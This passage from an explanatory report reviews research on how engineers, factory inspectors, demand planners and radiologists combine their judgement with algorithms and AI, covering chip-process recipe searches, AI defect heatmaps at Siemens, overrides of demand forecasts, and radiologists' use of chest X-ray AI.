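| Standard recipe, refined by an engineer | 3.01 | Yes |
| Algorithm's recipe | 3.25 | Yes |
| Algorithm's recipe, refined by an engineer | 4.03 | Yes |

The standard recipe was fast but chipped the wafer along half of the cutting lines. The engineer stopped the chipping by slowing the process down. The algorithm found an acceptable recipe that was 8% faster than the engineer's, and an engineer then raised that advantage to 34% with one round of refinement.

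The algorithm's lead over the engineer is less certain than it appears in the table. The best recipe it tried during the search reached only 2.81 wafers an hour, slower than the engineer's. The faster recipe was the final model's estimate of the best settings, which the researchers then confirmed on a new wafer. They tested each recipe on a single wafer and ran too few strength tests to rule out a modest loss of strength. The combined recipe also followed three weeks of automated search and extra human work, so more effort may explain part of its advantage.

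The algorithm also started with domain knowledge, because experts had decided how much weight to give speed, strength and neatness, and what damage was unacceptable. Even so, some of the settings it found for the final laser pass contradicted engineers' usual rules. Those settings worked, but an engineer with a veto might have rejected them before anyone found that out.

The difference in goals may explain why starting with the expert worked in one case and starting with the algorithm worked in the other. Lam's game ended as soon as a recipe met a fixed target, which left nothing for an engineer to improve. In laser dicing, a recipe that met the requirements could still be made faster, and the algorithm had already solved the chipping problem that had forced the first engineer to slow down. The laser dicing result therefore supports combining experts and algorithms on real wafers, but not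 the rule that the expert should go first.

### Newer algorithms and language models

Other researchers have tried to remove the engineer from the search. Gu and colleagues, one of whom works at Lam, trained a small neural network to work backwards from the desired hole to a recipe. On a simulated etching task modelled on Lam's, it reached the target in five iterations, which they compare with at least 20 for Lam's combined method and 84 for a senior engineer.

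The three figures are not directly comparable, because Gu and colleagues took the human and combined results from the earlier work and trained their network on a model of the process before they began counting. Five iterations would also not necessarily mean five wafers, because each update uses information about how the machine's output responds to every setting. A simulation can supply this directly, but a factory would have to run additional trials or rely on an approximate model.

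Letting an expert narrow the search carries a risk. The winning recipe lay outside the senior engineers' ranges for plasma power and two of the gases, so an algorithm confined to those ranges could not have found it, although it might have found another that worked equally well.

Language models offer a different way to supply the engineering knowledge that Lam's algorithms lacked, because they have learned some of it from text. Yanguas-Gil (2026), in *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models*, tested agents built on two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5, in a simulation of atomic layer deposition, which builds up a thin film by exposing a surface to two gases in turn. The agents had to find how long each dose should last for the film's growth to level off.

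The agents usually succeeded. Half of their recipes came within about 2% of the maximum growth, and they needed roughly as many trials as published human work. However, no engineers took part, and the agents had only two settings to choose. They did much worse when Yanguas-Gil altered the process so that growth never levelled off. At three strengths of this fault, they recognised it in three, six and five out of ten runs respectively.

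The agents' written reasoning was mostly sound. They tended to miss the fault when they had chosen to try only shorter doses, which did not reveal it. An engineer who read only the explanation would probably have approved it, much as the professionals in the attrition study accepted sensible-sounding text that did not match the results. To catch the error, she would have had to ask which doses the agent had not tried.

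Some newer systems combine a language model with a statistical model. *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (2026) describes an agent that directs the search and leaves the predictions and uncertainty estimates to a Bayesian optimiser. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) reviews similar work in chemistry and reports that such combinations have outperformed Bayesian optimisation alone, particularly when the language model suggested where to begin, which Lam's algorithms could not do without an engineer.

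*La Agente Óptima* describes one harder search, for a catalyst with 25 variables, in which a team of domain experts still found a more active catalyst, on average, than either of two language-model runs. With the same budget of 160 experiments, the experts tried a wider variety of mixtures, while the model concentrated on a narrow group and made reasoning errors that only human inspection caught. Two runs are too few to establish how often this happens, and results for catalysts may not apply to chip manufacturing, but the model failed in early exploration, the stage that Lam had assigned to its engineers.

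## Factory inspectors and AI defect detection

After engineers settle on a manufacturing process, factory inspectors still have to check the products. An inspector may have only a few seconds for each one, but she can test an AI's warning immediately by looking at the product.

The best evidence on how inspectors use AI defect warnings comes from a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024), Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues tested whether inspectors decide better when the AI also shows them where it suspects a defect. They then ran a similar experiment with radiologists. The experiments measured decisions and their accuracy, and did not include data specialists.

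### The experiment at Siemens

The researchers recruited 56 people, everyone available on one shift. All knew the products and had quality control experience. Each person had 35 minutes to approve or reject 200 printed circuit boards from photographs, or about ten seconds per board. Twenty-eight boards had defects, such as a missing or wrong component. A photograph of a defect-free board was always on the screen for comparison.

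Everyone also saw a quality score from 0 to 100. They knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could be wrong, but not how often. The researchers randomly chose half to see a heatmap as well. After exclusions, 22 people who saw only the score and 26 who also saw the heatmap remained. They had an average of 13.8 years' work experience.

With a cutoff of 90, the AI was right about 195 of the 200 boards. It missed two defective boards and wrongly flagged three good ones.

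### How the heatmap works

The AI learned only from photographs of faultless boards, 50 of each type. It compares each new board with them and bases the score on the overall similarity. The heatmap shows how much the board differs at each point, with blue where it looks normal and yellow or red where it doesn't.

To see what the score leaves out, suppose a simplified version of the software divides each photograph into 100 squares, rates each square from 0 to 100 for its similarity to a faultless board, and averages the ratings.

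| Board | Ratings of the squares | Score | AI's prediction | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large component of the wrong type | 80 squares at 100, 20 at 30 | 86 | Defective (right) | One large bright area |
| Faultless board in poor light | All at 88 | 88 | Defective (wrong) | Faint colour everywhere |
| Tiny component missing | 99 squares at 100, one at 20 | 99 | Faultless (wrong) | One bright dot |

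An inspector who sees only scores of 86 and 88 can't tell the real defect from the bad lighting. The heatmap shows her where to check in the first case and gives her a reason to doubt the second. On the third board, the bright dot gives her a reason to look closely that the score doesn't.

Senoner and colleagues describe the heatmap as adding no information from the AI's perspective, because both groups saw the same scores. But it also shows inspectors a location, which a single score cannot. The experiment therefore can't show whether workers benefited from understanding the AI's reasoning or just from knowing where to look, so a plain arrow might have worked as well.

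### What the inspectors did

The researchers mainly measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of defective boards a worker rejects and the share of faultless boards she approves. A worker who approved everything would be right about 86% of these boards, but her balanced accuracy would be 50%.

| Measure | Score only | Score and heatmap | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
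| Defective boards rejected | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Right AI predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | – |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | – |

The heatmap raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0). Without it, workers' overrides introduced more errors than they fixed. On average, these workers corrected about four of the AI's five errors but overruled about 13 of its 195 correct predictions, and finished with about 187 correct answers. Workers with heatmaps corrected nearly all five errors, overruled about three correct predictions, and finished with about 197 correct answers.

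An AI that is right 97.5% of the time makes 39 correct predictions for every wrong one, so workers could improve on its accuracy only if they were more than 39 times as likely to overrule a wrong prediction as a right one. They were about 13 times as likely with only the score and about 69 times as likely with the heatmap.

Almost all of the improvement came from workers accepting the AI's correct predictions more often. Judging from the averages, workers with only the score approved between 17% and 19% of the defective boards that the AI had correctly flagged, while workers with heatmaps approved about 7%. Without a heatmap to show them where to look, workers probably saw a low score, searched the board for a few seconds, found nothing and decided that the AI was wrong.

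The evidence about correcting errors is more limited because the AI made only five. The 86.4% and 96.9% in the table come from decisions about the same five boards, and other errors might have been harder to catch.

The experiment also doesn't quite prove complementarity. Nineteen of the 26 workers with heatmaps did better than the AI, but no factory workers did the task without AI, so nobody knows how well they would have done alone.

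Senoner and colleagues excluded six people who ran out of time, five of whom had only the score. The result held when the researchers included all 56 people, with the heatmap giving an advantage of 8.1 points. Among those who finished, both groups took about five seconds per board, but the exclusions may hide a gain in speed from the heatmap.

The two groups reported nearly the same trust in the AI, despite the large difference in how well they used it. When asked whether they could trust it, workers with heatmaps averaged 5.04 out of 7 and those without averaged 4.86.

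### How much expertise the heatmap requires

The researchers repeated the task online with 430 people who were not factory workers, and this time included a group without AI. Balanced accuracy was 72.4% without AI, 81.4% with the score, and 87.6% with both the score and the heatmap. The heatmap's benefit was nearly as large as at Siemens, so using it seems to require little knowledge of electronics.

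Expertise may matter more when the AI is wrong. With heatmaps, the factory workers overruled 96.9% of wrong predictions, while the online participants overruled 79.1%. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two groups differed in more than expertise, and half of the 861 people who started the online version dropped out or were ineligible for the analysis.

### The same test with radiologists

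In 2024 the researchers gave 113 American radiologists 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed at least one lung lesion. The radiologists worked online and had 35 minutes. Sixty-one saw only an AI score, and the other 52 also saw a heatmap.

| Measure | Score only | Score and heatmap | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% | 82.2% |
| X-rays with lesions identified | 90.4% | 90.4% | 71.4% |
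| Right AI predictions followed | 72.4% | 82.1% | – |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% | – |

Heatmaps improved the radiologists' balanced accuracy by 4.7 points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3) and the factory workers' by 7.7 points. The two confidence intervals overlap so much that the difference could easily be due to chance. The radiologists also had a weaker AI and a different kind of heatmap, so even a clear difference would not have shown that one occupation makes better use of explanations.

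The heatmap reduced false alarms but didn't help radiologists find more lesions. Going by the averages, radiologists wrongly reported a lesion on about 14 of the 43 clear X-rays with only the score and about 10 with the heatmap. The AI alone did so on three. Overall, radiologists with heatmaps were right about 79% of the time, compared with 90% for the AI.

Radiologists with heatmaps found on average 1.3 more of the seven lesions than the AI, but also raised about seven more false alarms. Their overrides therefore did more good than harm if missing a lesion is more than about five times as bad as a false alarm, which is plausible when a false alarm leads to an unnecessary scan and a missed lesion may be cancer.

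Radiologists with heatmaps were also less likely to overrule the AI when it was wrong. This difference may not be real, because the AI again made only five errors and Senoner and colleagues report no statistical test of it. If it is real, the heatmaps made radiologists agree with the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, but the increase was larger when it was right.

### Why a visible defect suits a heatmap

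A circuit board should look like every other board of its type. When the heatmap marks a spot, the inspector can compare it with the reference photograph and see whether a component is missing. Healthy lungs vary from person to person, so a radiologist has no such reference and must judge whether a shadow is a lesion.

The two heatmaps also show different things. The factory version measures how far a board departs from faultless ones, so it is evidence about the board itself. For the X-rays, the researchers used Grad-CAM, a method that shows which regions of an image contributed most to a neural network's prediction. It does this in three steps:

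1. It takes the patterns that the network has detected and where in the image each one appears.
2. It calculates how much strengthening each pattern would raise the lesion score.
3. It adds the patterns together, weighted by that effect, and lays the result over the X-ray as colours.

A bright region therefore shows what influenced the network, which may be something harmless. Assuming that it marks a defect is similar to the mistake data scientists made when they took a chart of what a model had learned as evidence about people. The researchers found that two other methods produced fairly similar heatmaps for the same X-rays, but this only suggests that the maps describe the network consistently.

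Explanations are less useful when people can't check them immediately. At the fashion company Tapestry, staff who decided how much stock to send to each store were more willing to follow an algorithm they couldn't interpret than one they could, according to MIT Sloan's *What is algorithmic aversion?* Seeing how the algorithm worked sometimes led them to overrule it. They had nothing like the reference photograph to check against, because the sales hadn't happened yet. Haag (2026) found in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* that, across many kinds of task, explanations added only a small average benefit to AI advice.

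### When a heatmap misleads

A heatmap that marks the wrong place can lead an inspector to reject a correct warning. Suppose the AI correctly flags a circuit board, but the heatmap highlights an intact chip instead of the cracked one beside it. The inspector carefully checks the highlighted chip, finds nothing wrong, and approves the defective board.

In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023) tested this in a simulated chocolate factory. Participants looked for faulty bars in photographs of chocolate moulds. They always learned whether the AI had found a fault, and for half of the experiment they also saw a box around its supposed location. The researchers simulated the AI and placed the boxes by hand, so they could control when the AI or its explanation was wrong.

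Participants decided faster with the boxes. They made fewer errors when a box surrounded the fault, but more when it surrounded an intact area and the fault was elsewhere. Eye tracking showed that with these misplaced boxes, participants spent less time searching the rest of the mould and looked at the real fault less often. People varied greatly, but the study provides good evidence that a highlight can narrow a search too much. The Siemens experiment didn't test this separately, because it classified only the AI's predictions as right or wrong, not the locations it highlighted.

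Müller and colleagues point out that the most effective visual cues also carry the greatest risk of over-reliance. An inspector who has seen a hundred accurate highlights has little reason to search outside the highlighted area on the next board.

A heatmap can also make a false alarm look justified. If dust has settled on a faultless circuit board, the heatmap correctly highlights where the board looks different. But *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) notes that a heatmap of a circuit board shows where the anomaly is, not its cause or the type of defect, so the inspector has to know that dust is harmless. The problem is worse in medicine, where *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) says there is only thin evidence that people reading medical images can use heatmaps to notice a model's errors.

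### Overrides on working production lines

Evidence about overrides on working production lines is also limited. The Siemens participants were inspectors in a real factory, but they judged photographs during an experiment. Far more of the boards were defective than inspectors would normally expect, which may have made the participants more alert.

*AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (Ünal, Okasha et al., 2026) describes a system on an active assembly line at Silverline, a Turkish maker of kitchen appliances. A robot arm moves a camera over each cooker hood, and an AI marks suspected defects on a screen and sounds an alert. An operator checks every marked area and decides whether to accept the hood.

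The defect detector was about 85% accurate. Most of its errors were false alarms on white hoods, where it mistook the illuminated button icons for surface damage. An operator who knows the product can easily dismiss these warnings. The system reduced the time per quality check from 82 to 61 seconds and the number of operators at the station from three to one. Operators also reported significantly less mental demand.

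However, none of the project's four performance indicators counted overrides, so they don't measure how often operators rejected the AI's warnings or whether those rejections were correct. The arrangement also protects better against false alarms than missed defects. Operators looked at the hoods 82% less often than before, so they had fewer chances to notice damage the AI hadn't marked.

Social pressure may affect overrides on a real production line as well, since colleagues and supervisors can often see what an inspector does. In an experiment outside manufacturing, *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) found that workers gained less from an AI that was 85% accurate when others could see how much they relied on it. About a quarter of the workers who would otherwise have done better than the AI alone failed to do so when their reliance was visible.

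None of these studies observed how data specialists respond to inspectors' overrides. At Silverline, the technical team dealt with glare and reflections by changing the lighting, fitting an anti-glare lens and adding photographs to the training data. Operators' decisions could be another source of training data, but a data specialist would need to check them first. In the Siemens experiment, about three-quarters of overrides by workers who saw only the score were mistakes, and so were more than a third of overrides by workers who saw heatmaps. A model retrained on those decisions would learn to approve some defective boards that it had previously caught.

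## Demand planners who adjust computer forecasts

Unlike a factory inspector, a demand planner has to wait for the sales figures to find out how wrong the computer's forecast was and whether her change improved it. Companies often keep both the original and the adjusted forecasts, so researchers have been able to score tens of thousands of real overrides.

Manufacturers and retailers forecast demand to decide how much to make, order and store. They usually need a forecast for each *stock-keeping unit* (SKU), one particular item such as a 500-gram tub of strawberry yoghurt. Software produces a first forecast from past sales. Demand planners, the domain experts here, then review the forecasts for important products, often in a meeting with colleagues from sales, marketing and production, and change the ones they think are wrong.

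Much of this software uses *exponential smoothing*, a statistical method far simpler than most machine learning. In its basic form,

next forecast = α × latest sales + (1 − α) × latest forecast

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly the forecast reacts. Suppose α is 0.2 and a company has been selling a steady 1,000 units a month when a customer who bought 400 of them goes bankrupt. The software forecasts 1,000 for the next month, and the company sells 600. If sales stay at 600, the next three forecasts are 920, 856 and 805. A planner who has heard about the bankruptcy can cut the forecast to about 600 immediately.

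### When a change reduces the error

A planner chooses how far to move a forecast as well as whether to move it, so the override formula for choices between two options doesn't fit. Her change reduces the error if it is in the right direction and less than twice the size needed. The first row of the table is an example from *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007), and the other rows extend it. Errors are percentages of actual sales.

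| Planner's change | Computer's forecast | Planner's forecast | Actual sales | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong direction | 600 | 650 | 580 | 20 (3%) | 70 (12%) |
| Right direction, too small | 600 | 650 | 700 | 100 (14%) | 50 (7%) |
| Right direction, far too large | 600 | 900 | 700 | 100 (14%) | 200 (29%) |
| Large cut | 600 | 300 | 350 | 250 (71%) | 50 (14%) |

### The size and direction of planners' changes

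Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, compared more than 60,000 forecasts with actual sales at four companies that used statistical forecasting systems. The companies were a maker of medicines, a food manufacturer, a maker of household cleaning products and a national retailer. The researchers also interviewed the planners and watched their review meetings, but did not compare the planners with data specialists.

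On average, planners improved the forecasts at the three manufacturers and made them worse at the retailer. Larger changes tended to help more than smaller ones, which often did harm, and cuts helped more often than increases. The figures in the table come from an earlier version of the study, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006). A change counts as small if it was below the median size for that company and direction.

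| Planners' changes | Mean error, before → after | Median error, before → after | Small changes in the right direction | Large changes in the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, increases | 29.1% → 39.6% | 20.2% → 17.6% | 55% | 74% |
| Manufacturers, cuts | 46.9% → 26.6% | 20.7% → 15.7% | 63% | 79% |
| Retailer, increases | 32.1% → 64.9% | 21.2% → 43.2% | 36% | 61% |
| Retailer, cuts | 40.9% → 28.5% | 25.0% → 20.9% | 77% | 82% |

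When the manufacturers' planners raised the computer forecasts, the median error fell, but the mean error rose by more than ten percentage points because a few of the increases were disastrous.

Fildes and Goodwin attribute the advantage of large changes to the nerve needed to make them. Senior managers will notice if a big change goes wrong, so a planner usually makes one only when she has good information. Planners seemed to make many of the small changes to show that they were doing their job. A consultant told the researchers that people in review meetings change more of the forecasts they see early on and approve the later ones with little scrutiny. The size of a change is therefore a sign of how good the planner's information is, and a planner who has only heard a rumour won't improve her forecast by making a bigger change.

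Fildes and Goodwin attribute the poor record of upward adjustments mainly to optimism, which planners may pick up from colleagues in sales and marketing. They also looked for evidence that planners had expected promotions to take effect sooner than they did, but found none.

Some of the contrast comes from measuring errors as percentages of sales. If the computer forecasts 600 and the company sells 300, the error is 100%, but if it forecasts 300 and the company sells 600, the error is only 50%. Raising a forecast too far therefore looks worse than cutting it too far by the same number of units. But cuts also went in the wrong direction less often than increases, a comparison that doesn't depend on percentage errors. At the manufacturers, 34% of increases and 28% of cuts went the wrong way, compared with 51% and 21% at the retailer.

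The retailer's planners also adjusted forecasts to guard against shortages. They might raise a forecast from 500 to 550 to cover unusually high demand, even though they expected to sell about 500. It is unfair to score the 550 as a failed prediction. But the planners still called these figures forecasts, so other managers could mistake them for expected sales, and nobody had worked out how much extra stock was worth holding.

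The computer forecasts were often poor as well. At the retailer, repeating the previous week's sales would have given a lower average error than the software did. Fildes and colleagues report that the companies hadn't tuned their systems properly and that none of the planners was an expert in statistical forecasting. Some of the planners' successful changes may therefore have corrected errors caused by a bad model. A data specialist could have fixed such errors for every product at once, leaving the planners more time for customer bankruptcies and other events that the software had no data on.

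*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) found the same pattern in a larger body of data, reanalysing about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Planners' changes typically improved the forecasts for only just over half of SKUs. Increases were more likely to do harm, and cuts typically helped, particularly large ones.

### Effects on profit

A more accurate forecast does not always increase profit, since running out of a profitable part can cost much more than storing an extra one. Two field experiments in spare-parts retailing measured profit directly and got opposite results on average.

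In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) studied merchants at a car parts retailer who could override what the researchers call a data-driven decision-making tool, a broader term than machine learning. The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They raised profits on products whose sales were still growing but lowered them on mature and declining ones, probably because growing products have short sales histories, so the merchants' knowledge of the market adds more to the data.

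*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports an experiment with 24 merchants and 17,476 products. It compared full automation with a process in which merchants could change the forecast before an inventory algorithm used it. The merchants' changes raised profitability by 4.92% on average.

The difference may be because the merchants in the later experiment changed only the forecast and left the algorithm to turn it into a stocking decision. Fildes and Goodwin had recommended separating the two jobs after watching the retailer's planners confuse them. Neither experiment tested this explanation, and the tools or the merchants may have differed in other ways.

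In both experiments, merchants did well with growing products. In the second, they reduced the average squared forecasting error for these products by about 61%, but barely changed it for established ones. The growth group had only 521 products, so the size of that reduction is uncertain.

Most of the benefit also came from the products that earned the most. Kesavan and colleagues ranked products by their gross margin in the previous year (units sold multiplied by the margin on each). The top fifth accounted for 97% of the total benefit from merchants' changes, while in two of the lower tenths the changes clearly reduced profit. Yet among established products, merchants changed forecasts for low-margin products almost as often (79%) as for high-margin ones (82%). They could have left many of the low-margin forecasts alone with little or no loss of profit.

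Even a merchant with useful information can make forecasts worse. Let *e* be the algorithm's error, its forecast minus actual sales, and let *h* be the merchant's change. The new error is *e* + *h*, and its square is

(*e* + *h*)² = *e*² + 2*eh* + *h*²

Planners' changes reduce the average squared error only if they remove more of it than they add. This requires the average of *eh* to be below minus half the average of *h*², where *e* is the algorithm's error (forecast minus actual demand) and *h* is the planner's change to the forecast.

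Suppose the algorithm is always wrong by 10 units, too high half the time and too low the other half, and a merchant always changes the forecast by 6. A change in the right direction cuts the error to 4 and the squared error to 16, while a change in the wrong direction raises them to 16 and 256. The algorithm's squared error was 100, so she has to choose the right direction more than 65% of the time to improve on it. If she changed the forecast by only 2 units, she would need to be right more than 55% of the time, but she would gain less when she was right. The spare-parts merchants did improve on the algorithm. Their changes added 2,361 to the variance of the forecasting error but removed 4,130 by offsetting the algorithm's mistakes.

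In a field experiment on automatic restocking, *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) found that store managers often overrode the timing of orders, postponing those the system recommended and rushing to place orders when it recommended none.

### Planners and machine-learning forecasts

A machine-learning system can use planned promotions, weather and holidays as well as past sales, so a planner has to know which of these the forecast already includes. If it already includes next week's promotion and she raises it for the same reason, she counts the promotion twice.

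van Hove (2024), in *A Planner-centric Approach to Judgmental Forecasting*, suggests showing planners what is driving a forecast, for example with SHAP values. Those values describe the model rather than the market, but a planner deciding whether to allow for a promotion does need to know about the model, so they suit this question, provided that she can read the chart.

Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl (2022), in *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting*, studied planners' changes to AI forecasts at a major European retailer. According to KLU's *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, their data covered 30 million daily forecasts for individual products in individual stores. Nobody can review every figure at that scale, and Khosrowabadi advised helping planners decide when to intervene and when to leave the system alone.

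In *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023) examined when people should intervene in machine-learning forecasts. They studied forecasts for about 1,888 SKUs that a multinational supplier sold through a large Chinese online retailer, and compared three arrangements, from full automation to human involvement in every step. Human involvement helped most with long-range forecasts when uncertainty was low, and was least likely to help with short-range forecasts when uncertainty was high.

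This is surprising if planners are most useful when something unexpected happens. Revilla and colleagues argue that when demand is hard to predict, a model can find patterns in large amounts of data that people would miss. Planners may also react to random swings in sales, as they did at the four companies. The researchers matched the products they compared on characteristics such as price and turnover, but other differences between the products could have affected the results. They also tested involvement throughout the forecasting process, which is broader than changing the final number.

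Planners may treat a forecast differently just because it comes from AI. McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, ran two laboratory experiments and analysed about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was replacing a traditional forecasting model with an AI system. People made larger corrections to poor forecasts when they came from AI, even when the two systems performed identically. McKinley and colleagues attribute this to people expecting more from AI and being disappointed.

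The stronger reaction can be justified, since a bad forecast may need a large correction. But the label alone is no reason to treat two systems with the same record differently. People also made smaller changes as the forecasts improved, so they were responding to the system's performance as well as its label.

### Limits on the right to override

The best argument for letting planners adjust forecasts is that they may know about a promotion, a strike or a lost customer that isn't in the data. This kind of information is sometimes called a *broken-leg cue*, after the example of a man who goes to the cinema every week but has just broken his leg. It can justify an override by a patent examiner as well as by a planner. Fildes and colleagues also cite experiments in which adjustments based on reliable information about a special event tended to improve forecasts.

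A company that banned planners from raising forecasts would lose this benefit whenever the news was good. Fildes and Goodwin calculate that such a ban would have increased the manufacturers' average improvement from 3.6 percentage points to more than 20, though they call the ban unrealistic for most companies. The 20 points appear to be the average gain on only the forecasts that planners lowered. The 3.6 points are an average across all the forecasts that planners changed, and on that basis the gain under the ban would have been about nine points.

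A milder proposal is to require planners to record a reason for each change. *Against your better judgment?* (2007), based on a survey of 149 forecasters and four case studies, recommends written justifications and later checks on whether the changes helped. In the survey, 69% of companies claimed to record reasons, but Fildes and Goodwin found that none of the four companies they observed did so effectively. Three had software with space for notes, but planners couldn't use those notes to explain their past changes.

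The researchers did not test the rule at these companies. Having to give a reason might discourage idle tweaks, but it won't stop all bad changes, because planners are good at finding explanations for random movements in sales. A company would learn more from the recorded reasons if it later compared each type with the results. It could find, for example, that its planners regularly expect too much from price cuts.

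Fildes and colleagues tested a minimum size for changes, though only on past data. They developed several rules on the earlier part of their records and tested them on the later part. The table gives the median error for forecasts that planners had raised or cut.

| Rule | Manufacturers, increases | Manufacturers, cuts | Retailer, increases | Retailer, cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the computer's forecast | 21.0% | 19.2% | 26.1% | 28.0% |
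| Accept every change | 21.7% | 18.3% | 41.8% | 19.4% |
| Block the smallest half of changes | 20.0% | 18.4% | 35.6% | 21.3% |
| Halve every change | 18.1% | 16.9% | 31.1% | 23.2% |
| Reweight changes with a statistical model | 18.9% | 18.4% | 21.1% | 11.8% |

Blocking small changes reduced the median error for increases but did not usefully reduce it for cuts, because many of the small cuts had been in the right direction. Fildes and colleagues conclude that the rule is unlikely to improve accuracy, since it leaves the large, damaging increases in place. They rely partly on mean errors, which appear worse under the rule but are hard to reconcile with one another. For the manufacturers' cuts, they report a mean error of 49.3% when every change is halved. If all the means covered the same forecasts, that figure could not exceed 41.2%, the midpoint between the computer's mean error of 52.6%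 and the planners' 29.8%.

A planner who isn't allowed to change a forecast by less than 10% might change it by 11% instead. The rule would then turn a small error into a larger one, which the test on old records couldn't capture.

The reweighting model had the best results at the retailer. It learned from earlier forecasts how much of the planners' changes to accept, treating increases and cuts separately. This keeps the planners' information but corrects their habitual optimism. Van Hove reports that *integrative judgment learning*, a newer method of combining human judgement with predictive models, beat ordinary adjustment in the laboratory and, in most cases, in the field. However, Fildes and colleagues warn that planners may put less effort into their forecasts or exaggerate their changes if they know software will shrink them.

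Another option is to block only the overrides that are likely to fail. In two field experiments on a pricing algorithm, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues found that managers' overrides could reduce profit, especially those the researchers had predicted would perform poorly. They also found that the quality of overrides varied widely between managers, so a uniform limit would restrict some people whose overrides help. A data specialist could build a filter from past overrides, but that data would be of little use when a planner reported an event that had never happened before.

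## Doctors reading medical images with AI

A demand planner sees the sales figures within weeks, but a radiologist may never learn whether she read a scan correctly. Researchers therefore use old scans for which the correct answer is already known from a biopsy or a panel of specialists, so that they can count both over-reliance and under-reliance. Medical imaging is also where doctors are most likely to encounter AI. About three-quarters of the 1,400 AI-enabled medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by early 2026 were for radiology, according to Knowable Magazine's *AI won’t replace radiologists but will change their jobs*.

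The research covers only domain experts. It mostly records doctors' decisions rather than their opinions, and no study had data specialists judge the same scans.

### An experiment with chest X-rays

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested 227 professional radiologists, most of whom worked for companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals. The researchers first released the study as a working paper in 2023 and last revised it in August 2026.

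The X-rays came from 324 past patients at Stanford. CheXpert, an AI model trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays, used only the image to estimate the probability that each patient had various abnormalities. The researchers independently varied whether the radiologist saw these probabilities and whether she saw the patient's clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results). The history can matter a great deal because a cloudy patch on a lung may be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough suggests pneumonia, while cancer becomes more likely without one.

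Most of the radiologists read X-rays from 15 different patients under each of the four conditions. Another 33 read X-rays from the same 60 patients under every condition, with at least two weeks between sessions so that they would forget their earlier answers. A further 35 read X-rays from 50 patients, first without AI and then with it. In these two smaller groups, the researchers could see how the same radiologist's answers about the same X-ray changed between conditions.

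For each abnormality, the radiologist estimated a probability and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists at another hospital. The main results held when they defined the right answer in several other ways.

CheXpert agreed with the panel more closely than 78% of the radiologists did. An ideal combination of a radiologist's estimate and the AI's would have done slightly better, with an AUC of 0.88 against 0.85 for the AI alone, so the radiologists' estimates contained information that the AI's lacked. When radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, their own estimates were about 18% closer to the AI's, but their average accuracy did not improve and they took about 4% longer. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average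 error, but only by 4%.

The AI's average effect was close to zero because it improved radiologists' estimates in some cases and worsened them in others. Estimates improved when the AI gave an abnormality a very low probability and worsened when it gave an intermediate one. They also improved when radiologists were unsure without the AI, and worsened when radiologists were already confident that the patient did not have the abnormality.

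Someone who reasons correctly should not do worse on average with more information, because she can ignore an uninformative prediction. Agarwal and colleagues therefore looked for mistakes in how the radiologists combined the AI's predictions with their own judgment.

### How an uncertain prediction can do harm

The model they fitted works with odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and new evidence multiplies the odds. In logarithms,

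log(new odds) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(own odds)

A radiologist who reasons correctly has *b* = *d* = 1 and counts only what the AI's evidence adds to what she already knows. The radiologists in the experiment gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own (*b* smaller than *d*), which Agarwal and colleagues call *automation neglect*. They also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although it was based on the same X-ray.

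An invented example shows how the two mistakes interact. Suppose 10% of patients have the abnormality. An AI prediction of 50% then multiplies the odds by 9, from 1:9 to 1:1, even though it may sound uninformative. If the radiologist gives the AI half weight (*b* = 0.5), she multiplies her odds by 3, the square root of 9.

| | AI confident that the lung is clear | AI unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist's own estimate | 40% | 5% |
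| AI's evidence taken by itself | Divides the odds by 9 | Multiplies the odds by 9 |
| What it adds to her own reading | Divides the odds by 6 | Multiplies the odds by 1.2 |
| Correct new estimate | 10% | 6% |
| Her new estimate | 18% | 14% |

In the first case, she adjusts her estimate too little, but it is still more accurate than her original 40%. In the second, she had already noticed the faint shadow that raised the AI's probability and had dismissed it for good reason. When she raises her estimate in response to the AI, she counts the same shadow again. If she recommends follow-up whenever her estimate exceeds 10%, she now sends the patient for a test they probably didn't need.

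Underweighting the AI can only reduce the benefit of seeing it. The harm comes from double counting, so it is risky to correct only the underweighting. If a hospital persuaded this radiologist to give the AI full weight, her first estimate would improve, but her second would rise to 32%.

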